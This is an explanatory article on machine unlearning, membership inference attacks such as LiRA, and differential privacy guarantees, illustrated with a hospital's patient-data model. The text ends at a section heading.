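# Differential privacy, membership inference and the limits of formal guarantees for forgetting data

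## What it means for a trained model to forget someone

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of chosen training data from an existing model. The computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act both give people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data. An organisation can delete a person's row from a database, but this doesn't change a model it has already trained on that data.

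### How records turn into parameters

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. Training starts with random parameter values. At each step, the software takes the next small batch of records, measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers (the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Training often takes many thousands of steps. The developer keeps the final parameters, and the model runs without the records.

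A model with a single parameter shows why a record is hard to remove. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and each training record moves it halfway towards that record's value. The first record is 10, so the parameter moves to 5. The second is 20, so it moves to 12.5. If the person behind the first record then asks for erasure, subtracting the 5 that her record added gives 7.5, but a model trained on the 20 alone would be at 10. Subtraction fails because her record also changed where the second step started, and therefore how far the second record moved the parameter.

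In real training, each update depends on all the updates before it. Shrishak (2025) lists this among the main obstacles to erasure in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board. Another obstacle is that nobody knows how a particular record shaped the parameters of a deep neural network, and the best available methods give only estimates that take a lot of computation. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that parameters, unlike a database, don't keep each record in a place where an administrator can find it. A developer can reliably take the record out of the training data and train a new model, but this is expensive for a large model and possible only if the developer still has the data.

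The order of the records also matters. If the 20 had come first, the parameter would have moved to 10, and the record with value 10 would have left it there, so the same two records give 12.5 in one order and 10 in the other. In practice, the software draws batches at random, starts from random parameters and runs on parallel processors that are not synchronized, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. Because of this randomness of training, different datasets can also produce the same model. In the example, training on the 20 alone gives 10 as well, so someone who sees only the final number cannot know whether the record with value 10 was used.

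### One request, and the model to compare with

Suppose a hospital in a region of 1,000,000 people has trained a model on the records of 10,000 of its cancer patients, one record each, to predict complications of treatment. Of these patients, 9,800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, an ethnic minority. One patient from group B asks the hospital to erase her data. Erasure requests from group B later reach 40.

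The forget set contains the records to be removed, one at first and 40 later. The retain set contains the rest, 9,999 at first and 9,960 later. The retrained reference is what the hospital would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Training is random, so retraining a hundred times would produce a hundred somewhat different models, and the reference is the distribution of such models. A removal method succeeds when the models it produces have the same distribution. Comparing one edited model with one retrained model reveals little, since two retrained models would also differ from each other.

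How much the reference differs from the original model depends on whose record is missing. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a data set of shapes that contains many circles and few stars. The forget set is two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because it has learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. The paper measures the effect with Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets a record right when the record was in its training data, minus the same probability when it was not. If 90% of models trained with the patient's record predict her outcome correctly, and 85% of models trained without it do, her score is 0.05 and there is little to remove. If the second figure is 30%, her score is 0.6.

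A patient from group B is more likely to resemble the star. Her one record is 0.01% of the training data but 0.5% of the data on group B, and the 40 later requests remove a fifth of that group's records. In *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) audited real diagnostic models patient by patient. They found that an outsider could tell almost perfectly whether some patients' data had been used, even where the average over all patients looked close to guessing. Underrepresented groups were disproportionately exposed. This may be partly due to the size of the groups rather than who the patients are. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, cites earlier audits in which group size partly explained why some groups were over-represented among the most exposed patients.

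### Four claims that all pass for forgetting

When the hospital tells the patient that its model has forgotten her, it may be claiming any of the following.

- **Storage deletion:** the record is gone from the hospital's databases and training files.
- **Retraining equivalence:** the model has the same distribution as the retrained reference, as if the hospital had never used the record.
- **Undetectability:** nobody who examines the model can tell whether the hospital used the record.
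- **Non-disclosure:** the model no longer outputs the information.

A membership inference attack tests undetectability by guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the attack fails, that is evidence of undetectability, but only against the attacks tried so far. A randomised training procedure has differential privacy (DP) if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a bounded amount. Because the bound is a mathematical fact about the procedure, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. In the hospital example, membership itself is sensitive. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) notes that inclusion in a data set of cancer patients can reveal that a person has cancer, even if the attacker learns nothing else from the record.

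Storage deletion can hold without any change to the model. For example, the hospital can delete the patient's row on the day her request arrives and keep using the same model.

A model can satisfy retraining equivalence without satisfying non-disclosure. Suppose the patient's sister is also in the training data, and the sister's record mentions a mutation that runs in the family. Even if the hospital deletes the patient's record and retrains from scratch, which is the most thorough removal possible, the new model can still connect the family with the mutation through the sister's record. Disclosure can also happen without a relative in the data. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a retrained generative model public details about a person, such as demographics and address, and obtains her health status because the model has learned from people who resemble her. They also tested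 an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It produced a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one, probably because the training data included holiday photographs from Disney World.

Retraining equivalence can also hold without undetectability. Take the simplest "model", a total. Suppose the hospital publishes the exact number of days its patients spent there, 61,240, and after the erasure publishes the new total, 61,203. The second figure is what the hospital would have published if the patient had never been there, but anyone who has both figures can work out that she stayed for 37 days. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact sum to make this point, which specialists have long known. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the definition,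 which constrains what the outputs are but does not limit what they reveal, as privacy requires. It therefore asks for two separate guarantees, one that the published results follow the surviving data and one that the whole series of results leaks little about any individual.

Cohen and colleagues mention an extreme case of undetectability without deletion, in which an organisation publishes one result with very strong DP and then ignores every deletion request. Nobody can tell from the result whether the patient's record was used, but the record is still on the hospital's disk. The result is still close to what retraining without the record would give, because DP bounds each record's contribution. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that a model trained with DP therefore needs no change when a single person leaves, since retraining would give nearly the same distribution. Shrishak points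 out that the contribution is still not zero, and the guarantee is weaker when 40 people leave. A failed membership inference attack is much weaker evidence than a DP guarantee. Shrishak warns that a well-built model may resist such attacks from the start, in which case the test gives the same reassuring result whether or not the hospital has removed anything.

Non-disclosure is the easiest claim to satisfy and the easiest to mistake for the others. The hospital can filter the model's output to block anything about the patient, but this leaves the parameters unchanged. The filter may also need to keep her details to recognise them, which can prevent the hospital from deleting her data from storage.

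### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Several groups of researchers argued in 2026 that the field should stop using one word for all of these goals, but they disagree on which goal should keep it.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for retraining equivalence with a precisely specified forget set. They find that research on large language models (LLMs) also uses the term for five other goals: making certain outputs less likely, scrambling the model's internal representations so that its answers become unreliable, overwriting one fact with another, training the model to refuse, and filtering the output of an unchanged model. They object mainly to the evidence used to show forgetting. Many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten when it fails to reproduce the reference answer, so a model that refuses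 every question gets a perfect score even though it behaves quite unlike the retrained reference. Rephrasing the question or training the model a little further often brings the "forgotten" content back. By their definition, the hospital's model should still produce the family mutation if the sister's record supports it, because the retrained reference would.

Triantafillou and colleagues make almost the same distinction but reverse the terms. They call the removal of specific records "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, including examples that are not in the forget set. In their terms, a patient's erasure request calls for untraining, while making a model unable to assist with weapons calls for unlearning. A hospital that reads "our method unlearns your data" in a supplier's brochure therefore has to ask which reference model the supplier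 means. For one person's record, the sense of "unlearning" that Yoon and colleagues defend is older and more useful.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, reject a retrained model as the standard for forgetting. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal them over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal private information about her. In their scheme, a developer would show statistically that outputs remain acceptable at some minimum rate on retained data, and that the system reveals a user's private information with a probability of at most, say, 1%.

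Some of their arguments are strong. They too got an image generator to draw SpongeBob, a cartoon character absent from its training data. A person harmed by an output gains little from hearing that the training data were clean. They also cite a proof that a dishonest developer can fabricate a training history that appears never to have used a record, which is the same coincidence as the two 10s, on a larger scale.

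Their argument that closeness to the reference implies nothing about behaviour is weaker. They flipped the signs of some weights in five image classifiers, changing the parameters by at most 2%, and accuracy fell by between 12% and 82%. That is a good reason not to judge a removal by the distance between two sets of weights, but retraining equivalence compares probabilities. If unlearning and retraining have nearly the same probability of producing a model in any given set, they also have nearly the same probability of producing any given behaviour, because the parameters determine how the model behaves.

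The same reasoning shows that the hospital cannot always meet both goals. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) introduces the term "deletion floor" for the error that exact retraining leaves on the deleted record. Suppose that error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the retrained model still predicts the patient's outcome well, and she insists on an error of at least 0.5. If the probability of every outcome stays within some factor of its value under retraining, the average error can grow by at most that factor. To meet her demand, the factor must be at least 10, which is far from equivalence.

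Alkhatib and colleagues concede that data protection rights mostly concern the processing of data, and that a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy a law that requires non-use. This matters for the hospital because the patient has asked it to stop using her record, and controlling the model's outputs leaves the record's influence in place. She may also want the model to reveal nothing about her, but the hospital would need separate evidence to promise that.

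The hospital first tests how easily an outsider could tell from its current model who was in the training data. Next it needs to learn what a DP guarantee means for one patient, how to train a model with such a guarantee, and how to check the result. It then removes one record, and later 40, when outsiders may have seen the model both before and after. It must test whether the removal worked and measure how it affected accuracy for the remaining patients in group B. It needs these results before it can decide, taking the law into account, what to write to the people who asked.

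## Testing whether a model reveals who was in its training data

Every record in the hospital's training data belongs to a cancer patient, so finding out that someone's record is in the data reveals that they have had cancer. Suppose an insurer has a customer's age, blood counts and list of common illnesses from a routine check-up, and wants to know whether she has had cancer. The hospital's model returns a probability of complications for anybody, so its prediction doesn't show whether she has. The insurer has to work out from the model's behaviour whether her record was in the training data.

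Geneticists faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether a mixture of many people's DNA includes a particular person's. At positions in the genome where people commonly differ, the method compares the person's own variant with its frequency in the mixture and in a reference population of similar ancestry. Suppose the person carries two copies of a variant whose frequency is 0.500 in the population and 0.501 in the mixture. The mixture is then 0.001 closer to the person than the population is, which is slight evidence that it contains their DNA. The method adds up such differences over some 500,000 positions, and it detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. Homer and colleagues concluded that the summary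 statistics of disease studies, such as the frequency of each variant, do not hide who took part.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, brought the attack to machine learning. They attacked models built through Google's and Amazon's online services, using only the models' outputs. They trained imitations of the target model, which they called shadow models and other researchers call reference models, on similar data. Because they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could train a classifier to tell outputs on training records from outputs on new ones. They then applied that classifier to the target. For models trained on 10,000 retail purchase records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, where guessing gives 50%. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it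 was above 70%.

They also distinguished what such an attack measures from the facts any useful model reveals about a whole population, like the family mutation in the hospital example. Membership inference measures what else the model reveals about a person because her own record was in the training data.

### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) state the test as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. In the version that follows, the players are the hospital and a tester.

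1. The hospital draws patients from a population and trains a model on their records.
2. It flips a fair coin. On heads it picks a record at random from the training data. On tails it picks a new record from the same population that was not in the training data.
3. It gives this record, including what happened to the patient, to the tester.
4. The tester may query the model and may collect other records from the same population, and then answers "member" or "non-member".
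5. The tester wins if the answer matches the coin.

The non-member comes from the same population, so the tester cannot win by spotting an unrelated difference between members and non-members. Because the coin is fair, half the records are members, which is far from true of the people an insurer might ask about.

The tester computes a score for each record and flags the record as a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, and random guessing gives 0.5.

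The simplest score is the loss. Training reduces the loss on the records it uses, so the tester can flag every record whose loss is low enough. But some records have a low loss even if the model never trained on them. Almost any model would predict that a 40-year-old patient with no other illness will recover without complications. Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a classifier of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories, and it was right 60% of the time. It was good at recognising non-members but no use for identifying members. It was right every time about the 1% of pictures with the highest loss, but only 48% of the time about the 1% with the lowest loss, which it rates most likely to be members.

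### The likelihood ratio attack, step by step

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which corrects for differences in difficulty between records. For each record, it tests whether the model behaves more like models trained on that record or models trained without it.

1. The tester collects records from the same population and trains many reference models, each on a random half of them, with the same procedure as the target model. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their experiments. For any given patient, about half of the reference models have trained on her record and half have not.
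2. The tester asks each reference model for its confidence *p*, the probability it gives to what actually happened to the patient, and converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Confidences lie between 0 and 1 and pile up near the ends. The converted scores can take any value and roughly follow a bell curve. A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.88 becomes 2 and 0.98 becomes about 4.
3. The tester fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on her record and another to the scores of the models that did not. This takes four numbers, two means and two standard deviations.
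4. The tester queries the hospital's model, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. This is the likelihood ratio.
5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the tester answers "member".

Suppose the reference models that trained on the patient's record have a mean score of 4, the others have a mean of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model scores 3.9, which is 0.1 from the first mean and 1.9 from the second. At that score, the heights of the two normal curves are proportional to e^(−0.1²/2) = 0.995 and e^(−1.9²/2) = 0.164. Their ratio is about 6, so the score is about six times as likely if the model trained on her record than if it did not.

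LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one that thresholds this ratio identifies the most members. The lemma applies to the probability of the whole model under each hypothesis, which nobody can compute for a neural network. LiRA relies only on the model's score on the record, so it is a strong attack but not the strongest possible.

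The full attack needs reference models trained on the patient's record, so a tester who receives a new name has to train new models. An "offline" version needs less computation because it uses only models that did not train on the record, and estimates how often such a model would score as high as the target. In the example, about 3% of these models would score 3.9 or more by chance. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline version identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

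### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks that are both right 50.05% of the time on average. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Against the hospital, attack A would expose ten of the 10,000 patients with certainty, but attack B would give an insurer no usable information about anyone.

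"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Attacks with similar accuracy can differ widely on this measure. On CIFAR-10, the loss attack had an accuracy of 59.4%, the attack of Shokri and colleagues 59.6%, and LiRA 63.8%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they caught 0.0%, 0.3% and 8.4% of members, respectively. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with a hundred categories, LiRA caught 27.6%.

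The AUC has the same weakness, because more than half of it comes from thresholds at which the tester wrongly flags over half of the non-members. For example, the patient with means of 4 and 2 has a high AUC of 0.92. But to flag her with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the tester has to set the cut-off at a score of about 5.1. Only 14% of models trained on her record would exceed that, and the observed score of 3.9 is well below it.

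Even an attack with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose the insurer runs an attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1% on all 1,000,000 residents of the region. It flags 500 of the 10,000 patients in the training data and 990 of the 990,000 other residents. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are in the data, is 34%. The low base rate also limits what an attacker can conclude from the likelihood ratio of 6. Before the attack, the odds that a random resident is in the data are 1 to 99, and a ratio of 6 raises them to 6 to 99, a probability of about 6%.

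An attacker with a shorter list does better. If the insurer already knew of 20,000 people who had been treated for cancer, and half of them were in the training data, the same attack would make 500 correct accusations and only 10 false ones. But the insurer would already know that these people had had cancer, so the attack would reveal only which of them were treated at this hospital. The attack does most damage when the attacker has grounds for suspicion and wants confirmation.

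*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that wraps around an existing attack and keeps the expected share of non-members among the people named as members below a chosen level. This is difficult because the attacker usually does not know how non-members' scores are distributed, and because the estimates for different people depend on each other. The method changes which people the attacker names, and if the underlying attack separates members from non-members poorly, the list should be very short.

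### LiRA under ordinary conditions

The high success rates reported in 2021 depended partly on how the experimenters trained the target models. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack with 256 reference models and changed the conditions one at a time.

They began with overfitting, where a model fits its training records much more closely than new ones. In the original CIFAR-10 setup, the model's loss on new pictures was 71 times its loss on training pictures. They then trained with stronger versions of the usual remedies, such as randomly altering the pictures and switching off random parts of the network during training. Finally, they also started from a model already trained on a large general collection of photographs. At each step, the attack weakened and the model's accuracy improved.

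| Training of the CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on new pictures | Loss on new ÷ training pictures | LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 0.76 |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 0.66 |
| The same measures, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.57 |

For the hospital, the last row would mean 52 correct accusations among the 10,000 patients and the same 990 false ones, a precision of 5%. The loss ratio is also a warning sign that a developer can compute without running any attack. Over 41 configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that models with larger ratios were consistently easier to attack.

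Jebreel and Sánchez then removed an advantage that most evaluations give the attacker. Researchers normally choose the threshold by looking at the target model's scores on records whose membership they know, which an outsider cannot do. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from the reference models alone, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. This made little difference on the overfitted model, where precision averaged 95% even when only 1% of candidates were members. On the model with stronger measures against overfitting, the attack's actual false positive rate averaged 0.033%, more than thirty times the target. Precision there averaged 91% when 10% of candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. When pretraining was added, these figures fell to 71% and 49%. Results varied widely from one target model to the next.

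The flagged records also changed from run to run. Across twelve runs with the same settings and different random seeds, the attack at its strictest threshold flagged 4,833 records at least once and only 367 every time, an overlap of 7.6%. Any two runs agreed on about half of the flagged records. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio was steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs, and most records that dropped out of the top group fell just below it. A hospital that runs LiRA once and protects only the flagged patients would therefore miss many others at similar risk. It would do better to treat a wide band at the top of the ranking as exposed, or to combine several runs.

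The paper weakens the case that membership inference threatens every model, but it doesn't show that the hospital is safe. Its experiments used modest image classifiers and one data set of shopping records. It predicts that scarce or unbalanced data could bring back the gaps that LiRA exploits, and the hospital has only 200 records from group B. The instability between runs also doesn't protect the hospital once it has released a model, because the attacker then targets that one model and its particular weak spots. The restriction on thresholds applies only to an outsider's attack. When the hospital tests its own model, it knows who the members are, and it should choose the threshold that favours the attack so that it measures the worst case.

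### An attack as evidence against a developer

A patient may want to use the same test to show that the hospital trained on her record without permission. This needs much stronger evidence, because a false positive would falsely accuse the hospital. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a true member. In their courtroom scenario, an auditor accuses a company of using sensitive data, and the company discredits the auditor by showing how often the attack errs on similar records. They argue that attacks can identify groups of similar records that a model has memorised, but not which record in the group the developer used.

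*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) goes further. It argues that the patient, to convince a judge, would have to show that the attack rarely flags her record when the hospital has not used it. For that she would need models trained in the same way on the same data without her record, and she cannot obtain them. Without them she cannot establish the attack's false positive rate, so the attack cannot prove that the hospital used her record.

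The paper allows exceptions in which the false positive rate is known. The clearest is when the owner chose the record at random from a list of possible ones before the developer collected it. If the model was not trained on the record, the record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first in a list of 1,000. Planted test records work this way, and so can watermarked data. The paper also accepts cases in which someone gets the model to output the record itself.

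### Language models

The same game applies to LLMs, with a piece of text in place of a patient's record. An LLM assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and the loss on a text is an average over its tokens. Training even one large model is very expensive, so most attacks on LLMs use no reference models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) describes the main types. The perplexity attack flags a text if the model's average loss on it is low. Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that an unseen text contains more words the model gives a low probability. Another common attack, zlib, adjusts the loss for how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, because repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it.

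These attacks often do little better than guessing, and for some time nobody knew whether the attacks were too weak or LLMs reveal little about membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target.

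When each model trained once on the usual amount of data for its size, LiRA beat guessing, with AUCs from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Training on the same data more than once made the attack much stronger. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 when it was trained twice on half the data. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. But at the lowest false positive rates, the attack sometimes caught fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones, so the AUC again overstated what an attacker gained.

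A hospital that adapts an existing LLM to its own patient letters would usually train on a small collection several times. This is closer to the repeated training in this study than to the single pass over web text, so the hospital cannot rely on the reassuring figure.

LiRA's predictions for individual texts were also unstable. For many texts, its chance of correctly identifying them as members was close to one half and changed with the order of the training data. Texts that the model saw late in training were easier to identify, and longer texts often were too.

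Hayes and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get the model to reproduce the exposed texts. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 were members, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and measured the probability of the next 50. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest member text. They found no correlation between a text's membership inference risk and its extraction risk. A hospital therefore cannot infer from a successful membership attack that its model will recite a patient's letter. It also cannot treat a failed attack as evidence that the model won't, because the study tested extraction only on the texts that LiRA ranked highest.

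The 713 correct answers also depend on the base rate, since half of the texts in the game were members. If only 1 in 100 had been, about 2% of the texts with scores this high would have been members.

### Newer text as the comparison

Researchers who cannot train reference models still need texts that a model has certainly not seen, and the obvious choice is text written after the developer collected the training data. One widely used benchmark treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. Similar benchmarks exist for patents and for questions on programming sites. Hayes and colleagues note that studies of this kind reported AUCs of about 0.8, while the same sort of attack often barely beats guessing in a controlled game.

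The membership inference game requires members and non-members to come from the same population. Suppose a hospital trained its model on patients from 2015 to 2022 and uses this year's patients as non-members. This year's records mention new drugs and billing codes, so a program that looks for those codes can separate the two groups without querying the model. An attack whose score reacts to unfamiliar codes will appear to detect membership when it is detecting the date of the record.

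In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that avoids this. They used OLMo 2, a family of LLMs whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data, so they could check membership. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and also on date and quality where they could, and discarded any candidate non-member that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. To check the matching, they trained a classifier that uses only the words of a text, not the LLM. It scored between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain, so the words alone no longer revealed membership.

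The study ran 18 attacks on this benchmark, 15 that need no labelled examples and 3 that learn from them, against models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best overall AUC was 0.68. Both the simple compression-based attack and one of the attacks that learn from examples reached it, so learning from examples added little for the extra work. The better attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86 on curated mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. The number of times a text appeared in the training data did not explain the difference.

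They then drew the members at random instead of matching them, and kept the same non-members. The AUC of every attack they tested changed significantly in at least three of seven domains, by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the perplexity attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression-based attack by 0.31. A badly chosen comparison group can therefore also make a leaky model look safe, which is the more dangerous error for a hospital that wants to reassure its patients.

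### What one exposure leaves behind

Matching makes two groups alike only in the respects researchers thought to match. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a randomised experiment instead. They repeated the official 50-billion-token middle stage of training for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, but replaced a small part of the data with new documents. They chose these at random, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. For comparison, they used the model from the institute's own run on otherwise identical data, a better reference than any real attacker would have.

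The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted into the training data once. In 85% of these pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. One exposure therefore leaves a trace, but the trace is rarely enough to identify the document as a member. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the attack caught 3.8% of the inserted documents. If 1 in 500 candidates were in the training data, fewer than 1 in 100 of the attack's positive results would be correct. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the share caught from 3.8% to 8.8%.

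Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52% of the short posts from a question-and-answer site and 5.5% of the scientific papers. Repetition again made detection easier. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack caught 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although the last figure rests on about 100 pairs. Later training weakened the documents' effect on the model but didn't remove it. Documents inserted early in the stage still had about a fifth of their peak effect when the stage ended, and the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

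Groups of documents were far easier to detect than single ones. With matched partners, 13 pairs were enough to give a test an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If patients' records behave like these documents, a group of 40 patients could be detectable even if none of them would be individually.

This result depends completely on what the papers are compared with. Because the model had trained on many other scientific papers, papers outside its training data also became more probable, by 0.042 per token on the study's logarithmic scale. Adding a paper to the training data had an effect of 0.023. In a comparison of 13 papers outside the training data with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection does not help, because the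 error is the same for every document in it.

### What a failed attack does not prove

An attack can fail on a model that did train on the data. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, attacks without a reference model had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57 on the same pairs, and none identified more than 1.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. An auditor who ran only those attacks would have found almost no evidence that the model had trained on the inserted documents, although it had trained on all of them. Earlier, the loss attack on CIFAR-10 identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a few years later LiRA identified 8.4% of them under the same conditions.

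Most of these tests assume an attacker who sees only the model's outputs. If the hospital gives the model file to a partner, the partner can also inspect the parameters and internal calculations, and an attack that uses those may succeed where LiRA fails. Banaei and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they claim their negative results only for the methods and conditions they tried.

A small test can miss a leak by chance. Suppose the hospital tests 200 patients and the attack identifies none. If the true rate were 1.5%, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out that the attack would expose 150 of the 10,000 patients. Measuring a low false positive rate also takes many non-members. Among 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% is one person, so a single unusual record sets the threshold for everybody. Low average exposure can hide a few highly exposed patients,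 as in the audits by Knolle and colleagues.

The hospital should run the strongest attack it has the computing power to run, which for a small prediction model means LiRA with its own data and a few hundred reference models. It should draw non-members from the same period and clinics as the members, and report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, along with the number of patients used to measure it. A successful attack shows that the model leaks, but a failed one shows only that this attack, with that kind of access, didn't work on those records. DP, by contrast, caps the true positive rate of any attack at every false positive rate.

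## What a differential privacy guarantee promises about one person

To limit what any possible attack can achieve, the hospital has to add randomness to how it produces its results. The simplest case is a single published count.

### A noisy count

Exact figures can expose information about individual people, as the hospital's two totals of patient days did. Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that refusing to answer revealing pairs of questions doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal can itself reveal something.

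The hospital can add random noise instead. Suppose 131 of its patients developed a severe infection, including the woman who will later ask for erasure, so the count without her record would be 130. The hospital draws a noise value *z* from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at 0 and falls off exponentially on both sides, and publishes 131 + *z*. The height of the curve at *z* is proportional to e^(−|*z*|/*b*), where *b* sets the spread. With *b* = 1, the published figure is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time.

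If the hospital publishes 131.5, the noise was 0.5 if her record was in the count and 1.5 if it was not. The curve's heights at these two values are proportional to 0.61 and 0.22, so the figure is 2.7 times as likely with her record as without it. If the hospital publishes 129, the figure is 2.7 times as likely without her record. Because the two counts differ by 1, no published figure can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely in one case as in the other. Setting *b* to 1/ε limits this factor to e^ε, so a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

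### The definition in words

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith turned this idea into a general definition in 2006. In the version that most work on neural networks uses, a randomised procedure *M* has (ε, δ)-DP if, for every two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

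The probability of getting any given kind of result from one data set is at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other, plus δ. The bound also holds with the two data sets swapped, so it applies whether the hospital adds the record or removes it.

When the hospital trains a model, the result is the whole model. The set *S* could be all the models that give the patient a more than 90% chance of complications. If 2% of training runs without her record would produce such a model, then with an epsilon of 1 and a tiny delta, at most about 5.4% of runs with her record would.

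The probabilities come only from the procedure's own randomness, such as the noise. The definition does not depend on how illnesses are distributed among patients or on what an attacker knows, and the bound has to hold for every pair of data sets, including those with very unusual patients. Epsilon therefore describes the training procedure, and nobody can determine it from a finished model alone.

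Some authors compare data sets in which one record replaces another, so the total stays the same. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, notes that the two conventions differ by at most a factor of 2, since a replacement is one removal and one addition. An epsilon of 1 under the add-or-remove convention may therefore be an epsilon of 2 under the replacement convention, so a buyer comparing two products should ask which convention each supplier used.

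Delta must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Suppose the hospital picks one of its 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's full record. This procedure satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/10,000, because any given patient has only that chance of exposure, yet it always exposes somebody. Vadhan describes delta as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure, such as publishing the entire data set. Procedures that add noise usually fail less severely, with a few rare results slightly exceeding the factor of e^ε, but the definition alone doesn't guarantee this. The examples below use a delta of 0.00001.

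### Reuse, repetition and groups

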